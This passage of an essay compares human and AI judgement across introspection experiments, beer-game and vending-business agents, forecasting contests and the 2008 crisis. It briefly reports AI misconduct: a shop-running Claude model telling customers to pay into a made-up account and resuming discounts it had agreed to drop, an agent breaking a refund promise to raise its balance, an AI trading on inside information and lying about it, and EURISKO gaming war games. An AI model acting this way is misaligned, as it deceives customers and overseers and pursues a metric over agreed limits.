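The model did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted idea. The volunteers handed the wrong photograph also had no warning and usually missed the switch, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

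In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, injecting 821 different concepts. The models detected an injection much more often than they could name the concept, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that a model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it was, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their own behaviour.

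*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations. By default, a group of features in the later layers pushes the model to answer no when asked whether it detects one. When an injection disturbs the activations, features in earlier layers suppress that group. Naming the concept relies on largely separate machinery. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found the same gap between detecting and naming in a small Qwen model. In the same study, however, Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when the injection merely pushed it towards the word.

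| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% at the best layer | 14% at the best layer | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% at the best layer | 13% at the best layer | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
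| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | none | *Did I See It or Think It?* |

The two rows for Gemma suggest that these rates depend partly on how readily a model reports what it detects. Training models to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the model detected nearly six times as many injections, but it also raised some false alarms. Training a small adjustment into the model raised detection by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

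The ability to detect injections also comes from training. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The researchers tested each stage of training separately in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and detection first appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Some of the hits are doubtful. With a concept planted, Qwen3-235B also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. When Lederman and Mahowald asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16% of trials. It answered yes more often to the real question at the same settings, so they think part of the effect is genuine. The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document about introspection cut the accuracy of a Llama model with 70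 billion weights from 75.2% to 37.9%, but raised that of a Qwen model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the more basic objection that a model reporting an injected thought may have detected only that something is odd, without being able to tell whether the oddity is in its activations or in the text. They added trials in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with some concept, but no thought was injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, Llama scored close to chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

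A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers get too large. It might be right every time, but Singh and colleagues would not count it as introspection, because nothing in it represents the system's own state as such. They don't claim models can't introspect, and they expect developers could train models to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

A grid company could still use a system that detects only that something is odd, just as it can use an alarm that doesn't identify the fault. But somebody would then have to find out whether the grid has changed or the software has gone wrong, and a system that can't distinguish a strange input from a disturbance in itself can't help with that.

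Models sometimes do better at describing lasting tendencies. Lederman and Mahowald cite experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues discuss, trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models reported those weights accurately. The students who rated a job applicant in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment mostly couldn't report their own weights accurately.

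However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing how they decided. A correct answer might be useful to a manager either way, but a stored self-description can go out of date if the system's behaviour changes in new conditions, which is when she would most need an accurate one.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to how it reached its answer. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up explanations that don't match their actual process, even when the prompt asks them to reflect. If a model writes a thoughtful paragraph about the weaknesses of a demand forecast, that is therefore weak evidence that it looked for weaknesses before using the forecast. People may be no different. Johnson and colleagues describe one view that people don't observe their own reasons at all, but infer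 them afterwards from what they did.

Singh and colleagues point out, however, that researchers can check a machine's account of itself against its internal computations. The work on Gemma did this for at least one simple kind of report, about whether the model had detected an injected thought.

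## How do people and machines compare when they run the same complex system?

A grid company cares less about how well a system describes its reasoning than about whether it keeps the power on. Researchers can test performance more directly by giving people and machines the same system to run and comparing the results. Letting volunteers run a national grid would be too risky, so researchers mostly use simulations.

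### People in charge of a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began such experiments in the 1970s. In the best known, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, an invented town of about 3,700 people with a town-owned watch factory. The simulation had more than 2,000 variables. A mayor could change taxes, wages, housing and much else, but had to learn how the town worked by asking questions and watching what happened.

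In another experiment, Dörner gave 12 participants almost unlimited power over Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa, and asked them to improve the lives of its people. Participants typically improved medical care and raised the food supply with measures such as fertiliser and wells. Fewer people died, and for some years the region did well. But the population then outgrew the harvest, and the participants' own measures usually led to famine.

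Dörner described the typical mistakes in his book *The Logic of Failure*. Participants dealt with whichever problem was most visible and paid little attention to side effects. They asked many questions at first but later mostly gave orders, often without checking whether earlier orders had worked. When a problem proved difficult, some switched to another one, and others concentrated on a small project they could manage.

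The few successful mayors of Lohhausen made more decisions and considered more of the consequences. They asked why things happened, treated their ideas about the town as guesses to test, and reviewed their own way of working. Intelligence test scores hardly predicted success. These habits resemble the metacognition that Johnson and colleagues consider the weakest part of current AI. However, Dörner observed the habits and didn't assign them, so success may have partly caused them by giving mayors more time to ask why.

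Experience seems to help. Dörner (1990) describes an experiment in which 45 executives from large German and Swiss firms and a group of students each spent more than 20 simulated years trying to improve living conditions for a people in a poor, dry region. The executives generally did better, although none of them had run anything like it before.

### How the beer game works

The beer game is much simpler than Lohhausen, and both people and LLMs have played it in studies. MIT developed it around 1960 to teach management students about feedback and delay.

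Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player receives a delivery, ships what their customer ordered if there is enough in stock, and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain. The factory brews its own beer. For the other three, an order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. The players try to keep their team's total cost down, but they aren't allowed to talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

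Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

Suppose the retailer wants to keep 12 cases in stock. Each week she orders as many cases as her customers asked for, plus however many she is short of 12. For simplicity, suppose every order arrives in full after exactly four weeks. Negative stock means she owes her customers beer.

| Week | Cases delivered | Cases customers want | Stock afterwards | Cases she orders |
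|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | −4 | 24 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 11 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| 13 | 20 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| 14 | 12 | 8 | 52 | 0 |

Her stock falls by four cases a week for four weeks because she ordered those weeks' deliveries before demand rose. She needs to order 16 extra cases only once. If she had ordered 24 cases in week 5 and eight a week after that, her stock would have been back at 12 in week 9. Instead she ignores the beer already on its way and reorders the missing cases every week, for 56 extra cases in all. Although demand changed only once, her orders climb from 4 to 24 cases and then drop to zero.

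The swing grows further up the chain. If the wholesaler follows the same rule and sees her orders at once, he will order 80 cases in week 8. He will also have run out of beer by then, so her deliveries will soon fall short and she will order even more. This growth in swings from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect.

### Ten times the necessary cost

Real players do something similar, though less abruptly. John Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that he published as an article in 1989, analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included students and senior executives. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the factories' orders reached an average peak of 32. (He had started with 48 games and dropped those with serious bookkeeping errors, which slightly favoured the better teams.)

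The average team's costs came to $2,028. Sterman couldn't calculate the lowest possible cost, because the game is too complicated, so he used a simple ordering rule as a benchmark:

order = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × cases on the way)

If the result is negative, the order is zero. *a* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and *b* is the share of the beer on the way that the player takes into account. The retailer in the table has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. With the best settings, which include *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the rule cost $204, a tenth of what the human teams spent. The rule used only information the players also had, but Sterman found its settings by trying many of them on the same game, so it had the benefit of hindsight.

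Sterman then worked out which settings best matched each player's orders. The average player had an *a* of 0.26 and a *b* of 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of the beer on the way. When he had a computer play by the players' fitted rules, costs fell by about 5%, because the computer left out their erratic changes from week to week.

After the game, the players sketched what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases. They blamed customers for swings that their own team had produced, and many said they would have done better with better forecasts. This was partly understandable for a player at the factory, who never saw a customer's order. But in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was, and the swings still grew along the chain.

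So people had a wrong model of a fairly small system and didn't notice, even after more than 30 rounds of feedback. A computer following a one-line rule would have beaten them in 1987 if somebody had chosen good settings for it.

### LLM agents play the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) let LLMs play all four roles and compared their results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played in 12 classes over three years. The paper cites earlier experiments in which experienced managers played about as well as students, which suggests that the students were not an easy opponent.

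Older models did badly. GPT-4o mini's costs were roughly twice the students', and two other models broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Newer reasoning models beat the students without any help. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower, even though it is a small model with about four billion weights.

The paper also reports a reduction of up to 80% for agents that had extra help. A separate program told all four agents what customers were buying, and a budget stopped them from ordering too much. One version of the budget was twice the total customer demand, which nobody running a real supply chain would know in advance. The results without help are therefore the fairer comparison.

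Help affected the models differently:

- Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs for all the models, by between 7% and 38%.
- Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.
- Asking the model to minimise a weighted average of storage and backlog costs, instead of "total costs", cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% and made almost no difference to the advanced models.

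The students may have been a weak baseline. The percentages imply that the average student team incurred costs of between 5,900 and 6,900, about three times as much as Sterman's teams, even though the students' game lasted 25 weeks and his about 36. If stock and unfilled orders cost the same in both studies, GPT-5 mini would have lost to Sterman's players, and Sterman's simple rule would have beaten every model. The game's standard demand pattern is also well known, so it may have been in the models' training data.

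Averages hide another problem. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times under identical conditions:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average. GPT-5 mini usually beat the students, but its worst run cost more than their average. Qwen's orders differed from run to run even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, and the differences grew along the chain and over time. A firm could tolerate a slightly higher average cost more easily than an agent that occasionally orders far too much beer.

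Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 100 times and used the most common answer, but this didn't make it more reliable, apparently because the answers shared the same errors. Like Sterman's players, the models overreacted to shortages or neglected beer already on the way.

Training fixed much of this unreliability. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play simulated games with random demand and rewarded it for low costs. When they tested it on the standard game, its average cost fell by 40% and its worst run cost less than its previous average. This worked when they trained one shared model on data from all four firms. When each firm trained its own copy to reduce its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The unreliability of untrained models is therefore an empirical weakness, though a company can fix it this way only if the firms in its supply chain share their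 data.

The software around a model also affects its results. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of organising an LLM agent that played the retailer while fixed formulas ran the other three firms. Having several copies of DeepSeek-V3 discuss each order gave that model's lowest cost, 19,400, but the same method gave GPT-4.1 its highest, 54,700. Having DeepSeek-V3 criticise and revise its own answers raised its cost from 25,400 to 46,700. Claims about what GPT-4.1 can do in such a system therefore need care, since different software around it might have changed the result.

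### Agents that run a shop

In the beer game, a player makes one decision a week. A shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, set prices and keep track of what is going on for months.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put LLM agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But all the models had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, an agent misread the state of its business, for instance by believing that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then turned to irrelevant tasks or gave up. Sterman's players also made mistakes about deliveries in transit, but they forgot about them rather than assuming they had arrived.

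A Claude model made similar errors in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, the shop lost money. For a time, the model told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model agreed and announced that it would stop giving discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

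Newer agents make much more money. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and, as *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) explains, adds suppliers who work against the agent. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. This was the best result until then, but far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs had estimated a good strategy would make.

The agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. This counted as good management when measured by the bank balance. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations, including online shops and a supermarket, where agents are also scored mainly on how much money they make.

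### Forecasting the news

People and machines can also compete at forecasting world events, and some of the human forecasters are very good. The events haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average is better, so forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they believe.

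In February 2026, professional forecasters were still better than AI models on FutureEval, according to the forecasting platform that runs the benchmark (Metaculus, 2026). FutureEval gives every model the same standard prompt and compares the models' forecasts with those of Metaculus users and selected professionals. It scores how accurate the probabilities are and how well they separate events that happen from those that don't. Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

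AI systems caught up sooner than that on another benchmark, ForecastBench, which uses a version of the Brier score. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that "parity" means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Either group could still be better at forecasting.

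On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Forecasters earned more points the closer they were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close, so updating quickly helped. A program that can check the news at any hour therefore has an advantage even if its judgement is no better than a person's.

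Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup doesn't prove that AI is better than the best people. Its human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, one of the start-ups, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares tournament results like these to exhibition matches.

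In the essay's view, LLMs generally have worse judgement than people because they lack the feel for how things go that people get from living. But an LLM can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and a fast machine can do that analysis. The agents still sometimes misapply probability, miss connections and show overconfidence, though people do too.

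Managers usually need to forecast what will happen if they take a particular action, such as what will happen to unemployment if a central bank raises interest rates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these "if" questions about a year before the essay, they did significantly worse. Experts consulted for the essay thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

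Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead a manager. Inflation may tend to be high in years when the central bank raises rates, because the bank raises them when it expects inflation. A forecaster who knows this pattern can predict inflation well from the bank's decision without knowing how the decision will affect inflation, but the bank needs to know that effect to choose a rate.

### Fixed rules

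Real firms can deal with the bullwhip effect by sharing their sales figures or paying for faster deliveries. The rules of the beer game forbid players from contacting the brewery or even proposing such measures. Deliveries also work the same way throughout the game, and the costs never change. The game therefore mainly tests how well somebody controls a system under fixed rules, and players gain nothing by noticing that the rules are wrong.

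Dörner's simulations are more open. He asked participants to improve people's lives without defining what that meant, so they had to choose their own goals, and many never made those goals specific enough to check. But the programmers had still decided in advance what could happen. For example, a participant acting as mayor of Lohhausen could not have discovered corruption if the programmers had left it out.

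World events don't follow a programmer's rules, so forecasting them is a better test of whether people and machines can cope with something new, just as weather records are a better test for learned weather models. However, somebody else chooses the questions and decides how to settle them. A forecaster can give an excellent probability that oil will pass $100 a barrel while the company that asked is about to lose its only gas supplier. A co-founder of Mantic told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced systems can also write their own questions. The Metaculus Cup gives no points for doing that, or for pointing out that the organisers have asked the wrong question.

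## What does the 2008 financial crisis show about human judgement?

Unlike entrants in the Metaculus Cup, people in the American mortgage market before 2008 could earn a fortune by questioning what everyone else assumed. Banks, rating agencies and governments also employed thousands of people to look for dangerous mistakes. Most of them missed the biggest one, or saw it and carried on. People who doubt that humans must stay in charge therefore often cite the crisis. Whether they are right depends on what the mistake was and who could have noticed it.

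### From mortgages to a run

Lenders used to keep the mortgages they made. By the early 2000s they were selling many of them to investment banks, which put thousands of mortgages in a pool and sold investors claims on the repayments. The banks cut each pool into slices called tranches. Repayments went to the top tranche first and the bottom tranche last, so the bottom tranche took the first losses. Rating agencies gave the top tranches their highest grade, triple-A, and many of the lower ones grades such as BBB.

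BBB tranches were hard to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official American report on the crisis, explains that banks therefore bought BBB tranches from many pools, put them in a new pool, and divided that into tranches too. The result was a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies rated roughly 80% of a typical CDO triple-A, although most of the tranches in it were rated lower. They reasoned that if one security in the pool failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

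CDOs soon bought nearly all the BBB tranches on the market, so lenders could sell almost any mortgage and had little reason to check whether the borrower could repay it. The big investment banks, meanwhile, were buying assets mostly with borrowed money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that, by one measure, some had $40 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, so a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe them out. They borrowed much of the money overnight, which meant they had to renew the loans every day. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had less than $12 billion of capital and was borrowing as much as $70 billion this way.

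House prices began to fall in 2006. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing could no longer do so, and they defaulted in many parts of the country at once. The defaults caused losses on securities that investors had thought safe, and nobody knew which firms held those securities. Lenders protected themselves by refusing to renew the loans they had made. A firm that can't renew its loans has to sell assets quickly, which pushes down their price and weakens every other firm that owns them. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. In September Lehman Brothers failed, the insurer AIG came close to failing, and the credit markets froze.

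### The mistake about correlation

Suppose that each of two loans has a probability *p* of defaulting. Let ρ be the correlation between the defaults, which is 0 if one default tells you nothing about the other and 1 if the loans always default together. The probability that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With *p* = 10% and no correlation, this is 0.1² = 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

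| Outcome | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loan defaults | 81% | 85.5% |
| Exactly one defaults | 18% | 9% |
| Both default | 1% | 5.5% |
| Average number of defaults | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a bank pools the two loans and cuts the pool into two tranches, the bottom tranche loses money when either loan defaults, and the top one only when both do. Correlation between the defaults makes the bottom tranche slightly safer and the top one five and a half times as risky. The average number of defaults stays the same, so somebody who checked only the average would have missed the extra risk in the top tranche.

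The mistake gets worse when banks pool the tranches again. Take two top tranches from separate pairs of loans, and a CDO whose own top tranche loses money only if both of them fail. Somebody who assumes independence throughout will put the risk at 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. If each tranche really fails 5.5% of the time, and the two failures also have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 2.9%, which is about 290 times higher. (The agencies' models did allow for some correlation, but far too little.)

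Data from good years could not have revealed the mistake. While house prices rise, a borrower in trouble can sell the house or refinance, so defaults are rare and mostly come from private misfortunes such as illness or divorce, which, unlike a national fall in prices, don't strike a whole country at once. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve until 2006, told a U.S. congressional hearing on 23 October 2008 that the data in the banks' risk models generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria". The fall in prices was a distribution shift, in a process that Landgrebe and Smith would call non-ergodic. But people didn't need new mathematics to ask what would happen to a CDO if house prices fell everywhere.

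### Who asked?

Some people did ask questions like this. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He warned that the financial industry was paying managers to copy one another and to take risks that seldom materialise but cause great damage when they do. The former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers called the premise "slightly Luddite". That year the fund manager Michael Burry read the documents behind individual mortgage securities and began to bet against them.

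Other warnings came from inside the government. Greenspan testified that Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, had come to his office around 2000 with concerns about predatory lending. Greenspan doubted that what Gramlich wanted would work, but expected a subcommittee of the board to investigate and make recommendations. None came, and he presumed that the subcommittee didn't think the matter important enough. John Snow, Treasury Secretary from 2003 to 2006, told the same hearing that in 2005 he had sensed something wrong in the mortgage market and called in all its regulators. Each knew about one part of the market, and nobody could see all of it. New guidance eventually followed.

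In the post *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, the housing blogger Calculated Risk (2011) recalls telephoning regulators in 2005 and hearing that they were very concerned but that political appointees were blocking tighter lending standards. This is an anonymous, second-hand story told after the event. Greenspan said he had voted for virtually every regulation the board moved forward on. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, pointed out that Greenspan could not vote on rules that never came before the board.

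Many of the people in charge did not question the assumptions they relied on. In the summer of 2007, Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages, loans to riskier borrowers, would be contained. Days before Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Christopher Cox, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said he was comfortable with the big investment banks' capital. Later that year he told Congress that, with hindsight, he would have wanted to question every assumption behind the SEC's programme for supervising them. The chief executive of Citigroup told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention.

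Correct warnings look impressive in hindsight, but economists also predict crashes that don't come. Measuring how well people detect errors would require counting those false alarms too. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, think supervisors who tried to follow up every sign of danger would face mostly false alarms. They consider the main channel of the crisis, in which banks kept the tranches they modelled worst, "practically impossible to discover before" it happened.

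The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) nevertheless concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Both views can be right. Gramlich didn't foresee how bad loans would bring down an insurance company, but he didn't need to, because tighter lending standards would have reduced the damage however it spread.

### Failure of people, models or incentives?

The Commission blamed people. It found that the crisis resulted from human action and inaction, "not of Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire", and that bankers and officials had failed to question the risks they were running. (According to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011), these were the conclusions of the Commission's six Democrats. Its four Republicans dissented, and one dissent objected that the majority's explanation was too broad.)

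Good evidence supports this diagnosis. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the Commission that it wasn't his job to decide whether the assumptions in the rating agencies' models were right. Wing Chau, whose firms managed CDOs, said the steady ratings had lulled him. Both men could have questioned the models, but they treated that as somebody else's job. If they are typical, the ability to question one's programming is of little use in an organisation where nobody has the job of doing so.

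Greenspan, who had questioned less than most, believed that banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders better than any regulator could. When Waxman pressed him, he said that he had "found a flaw" in his model of how the world works. He was shocked because he had had 40 years or more of "very considerable evidence" that it worked exceptionally well. Like the risk models, he had generalised from a long run of good years. His answer shows that a person can revise a basic assumption, but he did so only after the system that depended on it had broken down.

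*After the Crash*, a December 2008 editorial in Scientific American, put much more of the blame on the models. It argued that they wrongly treated huge market moves as very unlikely and banks' portfolios as unrelated to one another. It concluded that software should aid human judgement and never replace it. But it also reported that traders fed the models overoptimistic assumptions and faulty data to avoid setting off alarms, so the crisis looks like weaker evidence for human control than it would if only the software had been at fault.

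Something similar happened at the rating agencies. Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of one big agency's own model. The agency had often made the triple-A tranche larger than its model implied, and CDOs with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The model was bad, but people mostly made the ratings worse when they overrode it.

A third diagnosis is that many people knew the loans were risky but had a financial reason to keep quiet. Bankers, CDO managers and rating agencies all earned fees that rose with the volume of securities sold. As early as September 2004, executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but kept making them. Banks that checked samples of the loans they were buying found that many did not meet the lenders' own standards, but sold them to investors anyway.

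These people had detected the error but didn't correct it or tell the buyers. This supports the claim that humans notice when something is wrong, but it greatly weakens the argument that leaving humans in charge keeps a system safe. Machines wouldn't necessarily do better, because although software doesn't earn a bonus, developers can reward it for profit. In *AI and financial stability*, Daníelsson (2025) describes an AI that was told both to obey securities law and to maximise profits. It traded on inside information and lied about it. He adds that regulators know how to deter people with fines and prison, but don't know how to deter an AI.

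All three diagnoses are partly true, and they fit together. The models were wrong, the people who could have questioned them were employed to do other things, and those who did see the problem mostly lost money or influence by saying so. Even Burry had to pay for his bets for two years before he profited from them.

### "Can" and "reliably"

The crisis refutes the claim that people reliably notice when a model is wrong, but not the claim that they *can* notice. However many bankers noticed nothing, one example is enough to prove the second claim, and Rajan provides it.

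The claim that humans *reliably* notice is about how often they succeed, so a single failure wouldn't refute it if "reliably" meant 99 times out of 100. But this failure involved several large banks, the rating agencies and several regulators over a number of years, on the question that mattered most to all of them. They all relied on the same ratings and beliefs, so this was really one failure, but a financial system needs people who don't all make the same mistake at once. If "reliably" means reliably enough to trust with the world's credit markets, the crisis refutes the claim.

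The argument for keeping humans in charge needs a claim between these two. The claim that people can notice the problem is too weak, because it would be true even if one economist in a thousand noticed and nobody listened. It also leaves open whether machines could notice it. The software of 2008 calculated risks from assumptions that people supplied, and it could not question them. So the crisis can't show whether people would have done better than machines that could question the ratings.

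### The rescue as evidence for people

The best evidence for human judgement in 2008 is what officials did after the mistake. On 15 September the American authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and the next day they rescued AIG. Within three weeks Congress had approved $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would use much of the money to buy shares in banks instead. Officials changed both the method and the goal during the crisis. Bernanke had spent years studying the Great Depression and knew what had happened when the Federal Reserve let banks fail in the 1930s.

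No rulebook set out the rescue, and a scheduler with a fixed objective could not have carried it out. The rescue was far from perfect, and the Commission found that saving some firms but not others had added to the panic. But those flaws don't settle whether only humans could have done it.

Danielsson and Uthemann make this case for humans in the most detail. They expect AI to do very well at routine regulation such as detecting fraud. They think it is much less suited to preventing and resolving systemic crises, for several reasons. The typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, so AI has few examples to learn from. Crises have the same basic causes, including too much debt and a rush for safety, but each is unique in its details. The goals become clear only during the rescue, as ministers, judges and bankers find out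 what the others know and what they will accept. The two economists argue that people cope by drawing on law, history and ethics, and by deciding together.

In the earlier paper *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) made the related point that nobody knows how to turn "keep the financial system stable" into a precise objective. Any fixed objective is vulnerable to events nobody thought of. Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate the danger with EURISKO, a program from the 1980s. Nobody had told it not to sink its own ships, and it won naval war games by sinking the slowest ones so that the rest of the fleet could move faster.

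They suggest asking six questions about any proposed use of AI. The answers they give for two very different tasks are as follows:

| Question | Detecting fraud | Managing a global crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Are there enough data? | Ample | Very rare or none |
| Are the rules fixed? | Almost entirely | No, any of them can change |
| Are the objectives clear? | Yes | No, they are complex and conflict |
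| Does one authority decide alone? | Yes | No, many do, in several countries |
| Is it clear who is responsible for mistakes? | Mostly | Unclear even afterwards |
| How serious are mistakes? | Small | Very severe |

### Which of these reasons are principled?

The shortage of data limits people at least as much as machines. If crises struck at random in one year out of 43, a regulator who spent ten years in a senior post would have only about a one in five chance of seeing one. She has to learn from other countries and earlier centuries, mostly by reading. An LLM has read many of the same histories, and probably more of them. She may well make better use of what she reads, but that advantage would be a measurable difference in how well each learns from few examples. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that the problem is as difficult for human regulators as for AI, though they suspect it is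 worse for AI in some respects.

The argument about goals is sound for the kind of AI they had in mind in 2023, a program that works out the best way to achieve objectives it already has. They wrote that reinforcement learning would be impossible because "we cannot tell AI about preferences for things that have not happened". But nobody could have told Bernanke about such preferences either. He learned what Congress would accept by talking to its members as the crisis developed. Officials could likewise revise an LLM-based agent's instructions every hour, or have the agent read the minutes of each meeting. Whether the agent could work out from a meeting what a finance minister really wants is a fair question, but an empirical one. In his slides of December 2025, Daníelsson still describes the worst case for AI as an objective that nobody knows in advance and that can't be learned, but people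 couldn't learn such an objective either.

He also writes there that AI isn't good at intuition, and that its knowledge is most limited when people need it most. Officials in 2008 also knew least when people needed them most. The Commission reports that they thought risk had been spread out when it had been concentrated.

Danielsson and Uthemann point out that a severe crisis may require governments to change or bypass the law, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, and to take money from some people to save others. Only political leaders have the legitimacy to do this, and better software would not give a machine that legitimacy. But legitimacy comes from constitutions and elections, and a minister would have it even if all her forecasts were worse than a machine's. Legitimacy is a good reason for humans to make the final decision, but it is not evidence that they notice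 errors better. Giving humans the final decision may also protect less than it seems to, because a minister who can't follow the machine's analysis may have little choice but to accept its advice.

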